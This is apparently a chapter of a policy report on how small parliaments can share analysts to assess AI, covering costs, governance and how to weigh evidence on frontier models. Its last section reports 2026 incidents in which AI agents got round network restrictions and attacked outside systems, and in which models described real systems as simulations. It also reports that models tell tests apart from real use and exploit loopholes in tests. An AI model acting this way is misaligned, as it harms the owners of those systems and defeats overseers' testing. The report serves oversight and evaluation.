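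The auditing went better than the administration. Audit offices in Vanuatu, Fiji, Kiribati and Chuuk, a state of Micronesia, assessed one another against international standards, with help from colleagues from Tonga and Pohnpei who had used the method before. A parliament that offers to host other countries' AI analysts should probably consult its accountant about the administration before it consults its researchers.

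Dominica, Grenada, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Saint Lucia, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines went further than lending staff when they created the Eastern Caribbean Telecommunications Authority (ECTEL) by treaty in 2000. Its staff advise all five governments on licences, prices and the use of radio frequencies. Each state has its own commission to deal with the companies, and its minister grants the licences. Small states could divide work on AI similarly, with one team studying the models and each country making its own decisions. A regulator has the advantage of being able to charge fees to the industry it regulates, but a parliamentary AI unit funded by fees from AI companies would have trouble convincing people that its advice was independent.

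Many Pacific attempts to share services have gone less well. Air Pacific began as an airline that several island governments owned together, but most of them went on to set up their own, and it became Fiji's national carrier. Each government wanted the jobs and routes that an airline brings. The budget team gives governments less to compete over, because its briefs bring neither jobs nor routes and it moves from one country to the next. A permanent shared unit would be based in one country, which would create some of the same competition.

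Larger members also have less reason to stay. Papua New Guinea was one of the five main countries in the New Zealand-funded initiative, but it took almost no part after UNDP saw a chance to set up a national project there. That was reasonable for a country of more than ten million people. But the members most able to lend staff are usually the ones that need the others least, so a scheme needs to offer them something too.

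Some of the partners told Annawitt that poor coordination between donors risked duplicating work. The initiative, the Australian parliaments' own programme and New Zealand's parliament all trained staff in the same countries. A clerk with four employees may spend more time hosting trainers than applying the training.

### Twins and regional assemblies

Every Australian state and territory parliament is twinned with one or more Pacific parliaments. Victoria's twins are Fiji, Tuvalu and Nauru, the Northern Territory's is Niue, and the Australian Capital Territory's is Kiribati. Clerks ask their twins for advice on procedure and exchange staff with them. Twinning can also produce analysis. For example, Victoria lent a member of its committee staff to the 2022 budget mission in Fiji, according to the Parliament of Victoria's *Support for Fiji's budget scrutiny* (2022).

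Niue's assembly may be able to get a researcher most quickly from the Northern Territory, because the relationship already exists and needs no new treaty or fund. The territory has only about 260,000 people, so its parliament is also small. It has experience examining a government with few staff of its own, but it may not have anyone who can assess an AI system.

Regional parliamentary bodies work at a higher political level. The Pacific Islands Parliaments Group brings together parliamentary leaders, including some from French-speaking countries and US territories. UNDP supported its meetings, and Tonga's Speaker, Lord Fakafanua, used the group to get climate change onto the regional agenda. He would like the group to become the region's legislature, alongside the Pacific Islands Forum, where governments meet.

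The group can help parliaments agree on what to ask of an AI company that would ignore any one of them, but it does not tell them whether the company's product works. Annawitt recommended that UNDP consider supporting a permanent secretariat for the group, while taking care that all members benefit and that other work does not suffer. Such a secretariat could keep a list of AI questions that several parliaments share, which would take one person a few hours a month.

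### Pooling on AI

The Kuala Lumpur conference of November 2025, which produced the advice to map a government's AI systems before legislating, also addressed pooling. Recommendation 13 of its declaration concerns a shared AI platform for parliaments. This could be, for example, a library of other parliaments' reports, which would save a clerk some searching, or common software for transcripts and summaries, which would save more time but tie many parliaments to one supplier and its mistakes. Neither would provide the answer to a question about a particular country's hospital.

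A conference recommendation is also not binding and provides no staff. A Speaker who hears that the platform is making progress should ask who is paid to run it, and whether a parliament can send it a question and expect a reply by a certain date. Until parliaments can expect such replies, the platform is a form of exchange, like ECPRD, however good its software.

The European Union's national parliaments have a more formal arrangement. They receive each draft EU law and have eight weeks to object that the member states could deal with the matter better themselves. Every national parliament has two votes, so Malta and Luxembourg count for as much as Germany. If the objections reach a third of all votes, or a quarter for some laws on policing and justice, the European Commission must reconsider the draft. The AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021, went through this procedure.

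Equal votes favour small parliaments, but the procedure covers only whether the EU or its member states should act. Parliaments can also send the Commission comments on a law's content, publish their opinions on a common website, and send members to joint committee meetings in Brussels. They could use these channels to compare how their governments enforce the AI Act. But each delegation has to bring its own analysis. Luxembourg's eight researchers can prepare its members, while members from a parliament without researchers rely on their government's briefing.

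| Arrangement | What a parliament gets | Analysis or exchange? |
|---|---|---|
| Floating Budget Office | Briefs on its own budget, before the vote | Analysis |
| Assessments between audit offices | A report on how well its national auditor works | Analysis |
| Eastern Caribbean regulator | Little directly; the advice goes to governments | Analysis, but not for parliament |
| Australian twinning | Advice on procedure, and sometimes a researcher on loan | Mostly exchange |
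| Pacific Islands Parliaments Group | Contacts and common positions | Exchange |
| Kuala Lumpur platform | Depends on what gets built | Exchange, unless someone has to answer questions |
| EU scrutiny of draft laws | Other parliaments' opinions, and two votes | Exchange |

### An AI brief in the next budget mission

The Pacific parliaments could try pooled analysis of AI without a new institution if the next budget mission added a brief on AI to the ones it writes on climate and gender. AI spending, like climate spending, is spread over many ministries, often under headings such as software, consultancy or equipment, so a member reading one ministry's budget would not see it.

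A few months before the visitors arrived, the host's clerk would have to send ministries the letter used to map their AI systems. A visitor and a local researcher would then compare the replies with the draft budget and write two or three pages. These might show that the health ministry's patient-message software costs 80,000 dollars a year, that the tax office pays another company for a similar licence, and that nobody has budgeted for checking either. Members could put those points to ministers in the debate a week later.

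The team could reuse part of the brief in the next country, such as the passage on what current models get wrong with patients' messages, updating it as the models change. The climate briefs spread in a similar way, with the team applying the method in other countries after a first analysis in Tonga.

Some difficulties would be new. Budget researchers can find out what a system costs and when the contract ends, but they can't judge whether its test results are any good, so at least one team member would have to know where to find someone who can. Contracts are also more sensitive than budgets, which governments publish. Malta's government would show its agreement with OpenAI to an opposition member only in confidence, and a ministry might well refuse to show one to a researcher from another country. The host's own staff would have to read the contracts and pass on only what the visitors need.

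A government that funds the mission may also have paid for the system under review, or may want its own companies to win the next contract. The host's team leader could deal with this by keeping that country's researchers off the brief and stating on the first page who funded the mission. The brief would come only once a year, at budget time, so if a ministry signs a contract two months after the vote, members will not hear from the visitors until the contract has been running for most of a year.

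## Setting up, governing and paying for a shared unit

A permanent office could cover the months between budget missions. In 2025 the Commonwealth Parliamentary Association suggested that a group of island nations could jointly fund a regional office, offering specialised support that none of them could afford alone. The two-sentence suggestion mentions legislative drafting, research and IT support as possible services, but not who would host the office, what it would cost or who would decide what it works on.

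A shared unit would be a small staff that several legislatures jointly fund, direct and use to analyse technology. No group of small parliaments seems to have one yet. But small states and territories already share secretariats, regulators and fisheries commissions, and the statutes and accounts of those bodies are a good guide to the practical choices in setting one up and running it.

### Three ways to get an analyst

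A Speaker who wants help with AI can hire one analyst, keep borrowing staff from other parliaments, or join a shared unit. The amounts below are in euros, as are most of the real budgets cited later.

| | One in-house analyst | Pooled staff | Shared unit of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | About 150,000 | Fares, plus the days that the parliament's own staff spend abroad | 55,200 to 228,000 per member in the example below |
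| Available | All year, except during leave | One or two weeks | All year, in a queue with other members |
| Knowledge of AI | Whatever one person knows | Depends on who comes | At least one specialist |
| Knowledge of the country | Very good | Good, through local colleagues | Poor without a local contact |
| Who checks the work | Nobody | Visiting colleagues | The other analysts |
| Main danger | The analyst leaves or gives in to pressure | The donor stops paying | A large member leaves |

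A parliament's own analyst knows the ministries and can get to the committee room quickly. But the analyst has no colleague to catch mistakes, and in a small capital may have to criticise a friend's project. Borrowed staff suit work with a fixed date, such as the budget. A shared unit is best at questions about AI models, because it has to answer them only once for all its members.

A unit abroad can't easily collect local facts, so each member parliament needs a contact at home to collect them, even if it's only an assistant clerk working one day a week. A parliament that can afford very little should start with the contact.

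### Partners

A common language matters most from day to day, because members can read the same paper and comment on the same draft. A similar legal system matters for questions about rules. For example, a paper on whether an official should have to approve every AI decision on benefits will be far more useful in a country with similar courts and administrative law. Partners in the same region can meet more cheaply and often buy from the same suppliers.

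Sharing arrangements can break down even between similar neighbours. Jersey and Guernsey, two English-speaking islands in the Channel with about 100,000 and 65,000 people, shared the costs and expertise of their competition regulators from 2010 to 2020. The Government of Jersey (2020) attributed the split to differences in the islands' political and legal systems, priorities and political cycles. Legal differences would affect a shared assessment unit less, because its analysts would not have to enforce two sets of competition law, but different priorities would cause it just as much trouble. Before signing an agreement, each parliament could list ten questions about AI that it expects to vote on within two years, and the partners could compare lists.

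The most obvious group for a shared unit at the moment is in the Caribbean and the Atlantic. At a workshop in June 2026, delegates from the parliaments of Anguilla, Barbados, Belize, Bermuda, the British Virgin Islands, Saint Lucia, Sint Maarten, the Turks and Caicos Islands and the UK approved a joint statement on AI. They called for a regional framework that draws on shared parliamentary case studies, and they encouraged each legislature to name a contact and choose at least one follow-up action (CPA UK, 2026). Nobody promised any money. Eight small parliaments would also be a lot for four analysts, whose combined 880 or so working days a year would give each parliament about 110 if divided equally.

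### Host and legal form

The host employs the staff and gives them somewhere to work. A larger parliament already has a payroll, and its clerks understand confidentiality and the pressure of a sitting week. Fiji's parliament has coordinated a Pacific hub for digital innovation since April 2025, and staff from eight parliaments have attended its webinars, according to the Fijian Parliament. The parliament's ICT manager leads the hub. That keeps the cost down, but the hub can do only as much as Fiji can spare.

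A regional organisation would look more neutral, but most answer to governments, and a host's problems can affect its guests. The Parliamentary Assembly of the OSCE, a security organisation of European, North American and Central Asian states, traditionally holds its winter meeting in the OSCE's premises in Vienna's Hofburg palace. After the OSCE decided to give up a floor there, the assembly had to budget an extra 48,000 euros for the meeting, a 90% increase, its treasurer wrote in *Report of OSCE Parliamentary Assembly Treasurer Johan Büser to the Standing Committee* (Büser, 2026).

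A university has experts on site and routinely publishes its work, but it may also have interests of its own. The University of Malta, for example, developed the course in the government's agreement with OpenAI, so a unit based there would be badly placed to assess that agreement.

A larger parliament is probably the best host for most groups, as long as the role passes to another parliament after a fixed term. The Baltic Sea Parliamentary Conference, a forum for parliamentarians from the region, has managed a handover of this kind. The state parliament of Mecklenburg-Vorpommern in Germany managed the conference's money for about ten years without charge, and Schleswig-Holstein's took over on 1 January 2025, the start of a financial year. The conference asked members in December to pay into the new account, transferred its reserve in January and kept the old account open until every contribution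 had arrived. The conference's *Financial Report 2024 for the BSPC Joint Financing Mechanism* (2025) gives the details.

The simplest legal form is a memorandum between Speakers. It needs no legislation and suits a trial, but it can end quickly. Jersey and Guernsey shared their regulators under what Jersey's government called an administrative arrangement. On 17 February 2020 Jersey's economy minister telephoned a Guernsey politician to end it, Bailiwick Express reported. It ended on 1 July, although the Guernsey side thought the problems could be solved. Jersey then needed up to four new staff to run its regulator alone. In August 2021, more than a year after the regulators separated, a panel of Jersey's parliament found that the minister had failed to address stakeholders' concerns before the decision, according to the States Assembly's *CICRA demerger and Future Operation of the JCRA*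 (2021). A memorandum for a shared unit should therefore allow a member to leave only after a vote in its own parliament.

An association has its own statutes and bank account and can employ people, so the staff don't depend on the host for their jobs. But it has to register under one country's law, and that country's courts could order it to hand over files. A treaty could protect the staff and their files from such orders. However, governments negotiate treaties, so ministers would help write the rules for a unit that would examine their purchases.

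A treaty doesn't guarantee that a shared body will last, either. The parliaments of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania cooperate through the Baltic Assembly, which is based on a 1994 treaty. Under the 2011 text of its statutes, the assembly closes six months after any one of the three gives notice. Most groups would do well to start with a two-year memorandum and form an association if the trial works.

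### Staff and agenda

Four analysts can cover the subject if they have different backgrounds. One needs to understand how researchers test AI models and to recognise a weak test. Another should be a lawyer or policy analyst who can compare other countries' rules. A third needs to be able to read contracts and budgets. The fourth, the director, should have worked in a parliament and know that committees often need short papers quickly. The director should write papers too, because a unit of four is too small for a full-time manager. Member parliaments could fill one post by lending staff for a year at a time, and those staff would return with some skill in assessing AI.

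The unit's board needs people who can put a paper on a committee's agenda, such as Speakers, deputy Speakers and committee chairs, because skilled staff may lack the influence to get their parliaments to act. At the Kuala Lumpur conference in November 2025, representatives from the Cook Islands, Palau, Tonga, Trinidad and Tobago, and Vanuatu said that their junior staff had learned a good deal about AI but had no authority to change anything, while their leaders largely stayed out of the discussion, according to the IPU's *Helping smaller parliaments navigate their AI journey* (2026).

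Each parliament could send two members, one from the government and one from the opposition, to give the board the balance that made the former US Office of Technology Assessment acceptable to both parties. The West Nordic Council, which links the parliaments of Iceland, Greenland and the Faroe Islands, has six members from each, in proportion to party strength, according to Inatsisartut's *About the West Nordic Council*. Under that proportional rule, a parliament where one party holds every seat would send no opposition members. The council's presidency rotates every year, which would suit a shared unit.

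Every parliament should have an equal vote on the work programme, whatever it pays. Small members of other shared bodies already have more influence than their share of the funding would give them. Iceland provides 1.4% of the countries' contributions to the Nordic Council but has 7 of its 87 seats, according to the council's 2025 accounts (Nordic Council, 2026).

The board could reserve half of the unit's 880 days for questions that several member parliaments share and divide the rest equally. With five parliaments, each would have 88 days to use without anyone else's approval. Some of those days should be open to a single opposition legislator acting alone, as research requests are in Luxembourg.

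### Confidentiality, publication and outside money

A member who asks whether a ministry has bought bad software may not want the ministry to know yet, so the unit should keep each request confidential until the paper is ready. It should then publish the paper with the question on its first page. The parliament that asked could have two weeks to read the paper privately before publication. That parliament's board members could attach a page of disagreement, but should not be able to change the findings or block publication. Papers on shared questions could go to everyone at once.

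Contracts need stricter rules. An analyst who reads two countries' contracts with the same supplier may find that one government pays twice as much as the other, but the contracts may forbid anyone to tell either parliament. Each parliament could ask its government to include a clause in new contracts that lets the shared unit see the terms and compare prices. Until then, each parliament's own contact should read the contracts for the unit.

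Many regional bodies rely heavily on donors. Donors were to provide about a third of the 2025 budget for the secretariat of the Caribbean Community (CARICOM), or 37.7 million of 113.5 million East Caribbean dollars, according to Caribbean Today's *CARICOM Leaders Meet to Discuss Finances of Integration Movement*. The same share of a 600,000-euro budget would be 200,000 euros, more than one analyst costs. A shared unit could limit donors to a fifth, or 120,000 euros, and spend their money on translation, travel and training instead of salaries. Donors could choose the activity they support, but not the question or the country. If a donor government's own companies sell AI to the members, the papers about those products should disclose the grant.

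The unit should take nothing from AI companies, including grants, free licences, paid trips and staff on loan. It will need access to their models, but a few subscriptions at the normal price would cost very little. A strict rule has drawbacks because the people who know most about frontier models often work for the companies that build them. The unit could hire former employees if they declare their shares and don't work on papers about their old employer for a few years.

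### A worked budget

Suppose a unit of four analysts costs 600,000 euros a year. Salaries and the employer's social charges would take about 420,000 of this, or 105,000 per analyst. The rest would pay for travel to the member countries, translation, outside reviewers, an office and an audit.

The Nordic Council's figures are similar. In 2025, when it had 18 full-time employees, an intern and two student assistants, it spent 14.5 million Danish kroner on staff, or about 108,000 euros per full-time post. Its total administrative costs were about 152,000 euros per post, against 150,000 in the example. The Baltic Sea Parliamentary Conference pays its secretary general 80,000 euros. Salaries in many small states are lower than in Copenhagen, but a person who can judge tests of AI models could earn far more at an AI company, so a cheaper unit might never fill its most important post.

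Five members have GDPs of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1.5 and 2.5 billion euros. They split 40% of the cost equally and 60% by GDP:

contribution = budget × (0.4 ÷ number of members + 0.6 × own GDP ÷ all members' GDP)

The five economies add up to 5 billion, so the smallest has 2% of the total. It pays 600,000 × (0.08 + 0.012), or 55,200 euros. The table shows all five contributions and how they change with other splits.

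| GDP (billion) | 40% equal, 60% by GDP | All equal | 20% equal, 80% by GDP | All by GDP | 40/60, no member above 30% | 40/60 after the largest leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55,200 | 120,000 | 33,600 | 12,000 | 61,150 | 74,400 |
| 0.3 | 69,600 | 120,000 | 52,800 | 36,000 | 77,860 | 103,200 |
| 0.6 | 91,200 | 120,000 | 81,600 | 72,000 | 102,910 | 146,400 |
| 1.5 | 156,000 | 120,000 | 168,000 | 180,000 | 178,080 | 276,000 |
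| 2.5 | 228,000 | 120,000 | 264,000 | 300,000 | 180,000 | – |

Under the 40/60 split, the smallest member pays about 0.055% of its GDP, six times the rate of the largest. Dividing the whole bill in proportion to GDP would remove this unfairness, but the largest member would then pay half, and everyone else's contribution would double if it left. With equal shares, which the Baltic Assembly uses, contributions would rise by only a quarter if one member left, but the smallest economy in the example would pay 0.12% of its GDP. Under the 40/60 split, the other members' contributions would rise by 35% to 77% if the largest left.

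Pacific fisheries commissions use mixed formulas of this kind. The western and central Pacific convention, quoted in the WCPFC's *Scheme of contributions*, calls for an equal basic fee, a fee based on national wealth and a variable fee based on catches. The South Pacific commission (SPRFMO) raises 20% from equal fees, 30% by wealth and 50% by catches. In SPRFMO's *Contributions 2024-25 and Estimates 2025-26*, China's forecast share is 27.5% and Belize's is 0.6%.

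Charging countries by their catch makes sense because they earn money from every tonne they land, but charging parliaments by the question would discourage those that most need help from asking. If the five members used the unit equally, the South Pacific formula would raise the smallest member's bill from 55,200 to 87,600 euros.

Small members may accept an equal component more readily than expected. Liechtenstein and San Marino each raised their contribution to the OSCE assembly by 4,534 euros to reach 10,000, and Büser thanked five other delegations for similar increases. But a proposal to make 10,000 euros the compulsory minimum still needs discussion.

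Large members complain more about their share. In 2018 Jamaica's prime minister, Andrew Holness, objected in parliament to paying 23.15% of CARICOM's assessed contributions and asked for a scale based on "capacity to pay" (Jamaica Gleaner, 2018). ACAP, the international agreement that protects albatrosses and petrels, limits each country's share to 20%. With five members, a 20% limit would mean equal shares, but a 30% limit works well in the example. Averaging GDP over several years would also help, because one hurricane can shrink a small economy.

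The largest member has the least to gain from joining. It could hire its own analyst for 150,000 euros, or about 680 euros per working day. At that price, its contribution of 228,000 euros would buy about 334 days, but an equal fifth of the unit's time is only 176 days. Joining is a better deal only if more than about 22% of the unit's time goes to shared questions that the largest member would have asked anyway, because it benefits from all the days spent on those. If half the time goes to such questions, it gets the use of 528 days. The partners should check how far their ten questions overlap before they discuss money.

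Existing budgets suggest that 600,000 euros would be hard to raise. Seventeen parliaments, including Germany's and Poland's, together pay 246,000 euros a year for the Baltic Sea Parliamentary Conference. The six largest national parliaments pay 25,000 each, four others including Iceland's pay 10,000, and regional ones such as Greenland's pay 8,000. According to its accounts, Greenland's parliament, Inatsisartut, spent 253,000 kroner on the West Nordic Council in 2023, 289,000 in 2024 and 674,000 (about 90,000 euros) in 2025. The largest economy in the example is roughly the size of Greenland's, and its legislature would have to pay two and a half times the 2025 amount. Most groups would probably have to start with two analysts, which would halve every figure in the table.

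### Notice, reserve and late payment

A member that leaves should keep paying for 18 months after giving notice, so that the others have time to budget for its share. If the largest member gives notice just after the others finish drafting their budgets for the coming year, they can't add money until the following year's budget. If drafting ends six months before the financial year begins, the replacement money may take 18 months to arrive.

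The Baltic Sea conference needed seven months to do this for much smaller sums. It lost 33,644 euros a year when the Russian parliaments left after the invasion of Ukraine. In November 2022 its standing committee raised the fees, unchanged since 2007, and the last parliament approved the increase in June 2023.

In the example, the worst case is that the largest member stops paying at once. Eighteen months without its 228,000 euros a year would cost the unit 342,000 euros, or about seven months of spending, so that is a sensible target for the reserve. The Baltic Sea conference had 213,442 euros in reserve at the end of 2024, about ten months of its budget. That reserve grew partly by luck, because the secretary general took no pay for a year and the pandemic cut travel. A shared unit that saved 5% of its budget each year would need more than eleven years to reach the target. A single grant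 at the start could fill the reserve, and the unit would lose no regular income when the donor left.

A required reserve doesn't protect a body that keeps drawing on it. The OSCE assembly's rules require a reserve equal to a full year's budget and an emergency reserve of another half year. In early 2026 the emergency reserve held 2.19 million euros, but the full-year reserve stood at minus 793,000, according to *Report of OSCE PA Treasurer Johan Büser* (2026). Their combined total had halved in five years. Büser blames mainly Russia, which has left about 1.02 million euros unpaid since 2022. Yet more than half of the withdrawals came in the 2021–22 financial year, when the assembly used 401,000 euros to lower its members' contributions and 355,000 to correct its accounts for staff holidays. Shared units also owe their staff holiday and notice pay, and the reserve should cover both.

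The assembly's members could not reach the consensus needed to raise its budget and make up for Russia's missing money. A shared unit needs a rule for such deadlocks. If the board can't agree on a budget, last year's could continue, minus any contribution that the unit no longer expects. The statutes could also limit how much the remaining members' bills rise after a departure. With a limit of 25%, the four remaining members in the example would together pay 465,000 euros, enough for three analysts, one fewer than before. No member would face a 77% increase.

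Late payment is more common than departure. SPREP, the Pacific's regional environment programme, had received 68% of its 2026 contributions by the end of May and was still owed 662,435 US dollars, including debts from earlier years, according to its *Report on Membership Contribution* (2026). Fines can make matters worse. Jamaica owed CARICOM just under 500 million Jamaican dollars in 2018, and its foreign minister complained that "penalties and interest are killing us". The Baltic Sea Parliamentary Conference's *Statutes and Rules of Procedure* (2022) are gentler, allowing only parliaments that contribute to vote on money. A shared unit could add a rule suspending the 88 days of any parliament more than six months behind until it pays, while still letting its members read the published papers.

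### How a shared unit can go wrong

The host's questions can crowd out everyone else's, because its legislators can stop an analyst in the corridor while the others have to write an email. This will show up first in the analysts' time records, if they log quick favours as well as formal papers. If the host has used up its 88 days by June, the director should refuse its further requests unless nobody else is waiting and the host pays for the extra days. Jersey's minister justified the break with Guernsey partly by arguing that a separate regulator could focus on matters affecting people in Jersey. Nothing suggests that Guernsey had taken more than its share, but a member legislature may leave simply because it feels that its questions come second.

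Donors usually announce when their funding will end. Standards Australia's *Responsible Adoption of AI in the Pacific*, a project to help six governments with AI, runs only from June 2026 to March 2027. Ten months is enough to write guidance papers, but not to build up a staff. Members should be concerned if a grant has 18 months left and none of them has planned for its replacement, since that may be the last chance to get the money into the next budgets.

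A unit can also become an adviser to the executive without anyone intending it. Ministries have more staff to write requests than committees do, and more reason to want a favourable paper. Warning signs are more than a few requests coming from ministers, or a ministry seeing drafts before the committee does. The unit's rules should bar ministers from sitting on the board and from making requests. A ministry could still check a draft for factual errors, but only when the committee chair has it too. The contribution should come from the parliament's own budget, because a finance minister who pays it every year can also delay it.

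The last danger is that one key analyst resigns. In a staff of four, that analyst is likely to be the person who understands the tests of AI models. The same name on every technical paper is a warning sign, as is an analyst who never takes a holiday. Two people should work on every paper, so that the unit doesn't fall behind as the Pacific's audit association did when key staff left. The unit could also pay a researcher at a university or an independent evaluator a small yearly fee to step in at short notice.

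Fixed-term contracts make departures easier to plan for. The Nordic Council gives all its full-time staff five-year contracts, which it can extend by three years. A new unit that hired its four staff in the same month on these terms might lose them all at once five years later. Its first contracts should run for three, four, five and six years.

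## Assessing a frontier AI question with evidence produced elsewhere

A unit of four analysts cannot run the large tests that show what a frontier model can do, because they require expensive computing, specialist staff and sometimes access that only the developer can give. But the unit can use the results of other people's tests, most of which are free, if it knows who produced them and how far to trust them.

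### Who publishes the evidence

Most evidence on frontier models comes from the International AI Safety Report, the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, public evaluation institutes, independent evaluators, and the system cards in which developers report on their own models.

| Source | Who writes it | How often | What it can show | Do small states have a seat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | More than 30 people, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio | Yearly, with shorter updates | What researchers know and dispute about the most capable models | No. Every country that nominated an adviser has at least five million people |
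| UN scientific panel | 40 experts whom the General Assembly appointed | Yearly, with briefs on single subjects | Effects on health, work, rights and security as well as the models themselves | Yes, two of the 40 members come from small states |
| Public evaluation institutes | Government testers in nine countries and the EU | No fixed schedule | How models behave in tests, and how to test well | No. Malta and Luxembourg have only the EU's seat |
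| Independent evaluators | Research groups such as METR in the United States | Often after a new model or an incident | What a company's own account leaves out | No, but their published reports are free |
| System cards | The developer | With each major model | The developer's tests, known limits and safeguards | No, but anyone can read them |

The International AI Safety Report is the best place to start. World leaders asked for it at a summit in Britain in 2023, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February. More than 100 experts contributed. AI companies commented on drafts, but the writers had full control over the content. The report recommends no policies, so a committee can use its findings in an options paper without adopting someone else's policy preferences. The British government's open licence also lets a clerk copy or translate passages free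 of charge.

The report goes out of date quickly. In February it described AI agents that could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer half an hour, and by December that description was far out of date. In 2025 the team began publishing shorter updates between editions to give decision-makers more timely information, according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*. The 2026 edition leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the first edition covered, so a committee considering software for a benefits office would need the 2025 edition too.

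The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covers more of these subjects. Its first report, the *Preliminary Report* of July 2026, includes sections on health, education, the economy and human rights. The full text is available in English and French, which would suit a parliament like Vanuatu's, and the summary is available in all six UN languages. The next annual report is due in time for a meeting in New York in May 2027.

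The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* lists people from small states, including Alvitta Ottley from Saint Kitts and Nevis and Awa Bousso Dramé from Cabo Verde. They serve in a personal capacity, but a Speaker in the Caribbean or West Africa could ask them to brief legislators. The list also includes employees of Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce, which matters if one of those companies is bidding for the contract.

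The public evaluation institutes share methods through an international network that Britain coordinates. Its ten members met in Seoul in July and completed their first guidance document, which explains to outside evaluators how to choose tests, make results comparable and keep proper records. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes this work and links to papers by several members. The most useful of these for a small unit is from France's institute. It advises evaluators with limited resources to first identify the decision the test will inform and the results that would change that decision, and then to start with light testing.

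*OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported in August that the White House has a framework for evaluating frontier models but decided not to release it. A small parliament therefore cannot assume that a model sold in the United States has passed a test whose details are public.

### Reading a test result

If a system card reports that a model handled 98% of practice benefit claims correctly, an analyst should find out who ran the test before giving members that figure. The developer knows the model best but wants to sell it. An outside tester has less to gain, but often needs the developer's permission to see more than the public can. Some secrecy is reasonable. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should explain their aims and methods while holding back details that would help people build weapons or defeat safeguards. A test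 of benefit claims contains few such details, so a refusal to explain it should count against the result.

The analyst should then check which version of the model the evidence covers. In September Anthropic recreated a situation in which one of its models, Claude Mythos 5, had attacked real computer systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of the trials, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. A committee that relied on the newer models' results to buy a service running on Mythos 5 would badly underestimate the danger. The contract should name the model and require a new test before the supplier changes it.

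The help that a model receives during a test also affects its score. Testers can give it extra tools, more time or several attempts, and can switch off safeguards that customers would normally have. These tests show what the model is capable of, which is what a cyber agency worried about attackers needs to know, while a benefits office needs to know how the finished product will behave with its safeguards on and the office's own data. Singapore's institute recommends testing the whole system in a realistic setting and judging how it reached an answer as well as whether the answer was right. Low scores also need scrutiny, because the tester may not have tried very hard.

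Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence than bad behaviour. If a system card reports that the model often mentioned being tested, an analyst should give its good results less weight and look for records from real use, such as complaints or logs from another government that already has the system.

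A model can also wrongly describe a real system as a simulation. During the incidents that Anthropic investigated, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it was connected to real systems. When Anthropic changed the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but largely carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic conceded that what the model wrote did not justify such strong claims about what it believed. For a committee, records of what a system did are better evidence than the system's explanations.

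### Comparing company and outside accounts

The security incidents of 2026 show how much an account can change once outsiders see the records. Between May and July, agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got round restrictions on their network access. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research examine the records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack. Earlier accounts had suggested one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

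The visitors planned to stay two days. They noticed gaps in the records they received and returned twice, for six days in all. OpenAI gave them a fuller set each time they asked. The visitors took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about 400,000 dollars.

OpenAI set the dates and subjects of the investigation and could remove unpublished information from the report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, although the researchers' private report to the company had more than 100. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the removals they point out, nothing important to their conclusions is missing. They also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. This disclosure is unusually frank, and a committee could ask any evaluator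 for the same information about money, scope and removals.

OpenAI published its own report on the same day, 26 August. It drew partly on the outside findings, so a point that appears in both reports has not necessarily been confirmed twice. The outside team did not check OpenAI's claims or its planned remedies. A government buying OpenAI's agents would learn a good deal from the outside report about what went wrong, but not whether the repairs work. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) points out what OpenAI had still not disclosed. Comparing what each report leaves out is often a quick way to find questions for a vendor.

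Anthropic's account changed too. On 30 July the company disclosed three incidents in which its models had entered real outside systems during security exercises, and described them as closer to operational failures than to a fault in the models. In September it concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Staff had found a fourth incident while gathering records for METR, so preparing for an outside investigation had produced new evidence before METR published anything.

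Anthropic's tests before release had not detected misalignment this severe. A system card is therefore a record of what the developer looked for. An analyst can accept a fault that a card reports, because the company had an incentive to leave it out, but should not treat a card that reports no faults as proof of safety.

Accidents also happen in tests run by public bodies. Britain's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access for these tests.

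The best single document for members is probably *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief on the OpenAI case by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. It draws on METR's investigation and disclosures by both companies, and offers options without recommending any. It concludes that people overlooked basic cybersecurity and that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. But it adds little new evidence about the event, so an analyst should not count it as independent confirmation of what happened.

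*The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) objects that the panel blames the model for a company's failure. It argues that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, and that existing liability law already gives governments grounds to act. The panel would answer that stopping one incident does not show that people can control more capable agents. A committee does not have to settle this before it votes. The contract needs technical limits on what agents can reach if the panel is right, and a clause that makes the supplier pay for damage if the critics are right. The committee can easily ask for both before signing.

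Lawsuits may produce more evidence, because they can force a company to disclose documents it would not volunteer. California sued OpenAI in November over 80 incidents of lost control (Linford, 2026, *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court*). Changing supplier would not avoid the problem, because METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder.

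### A six-week assessment

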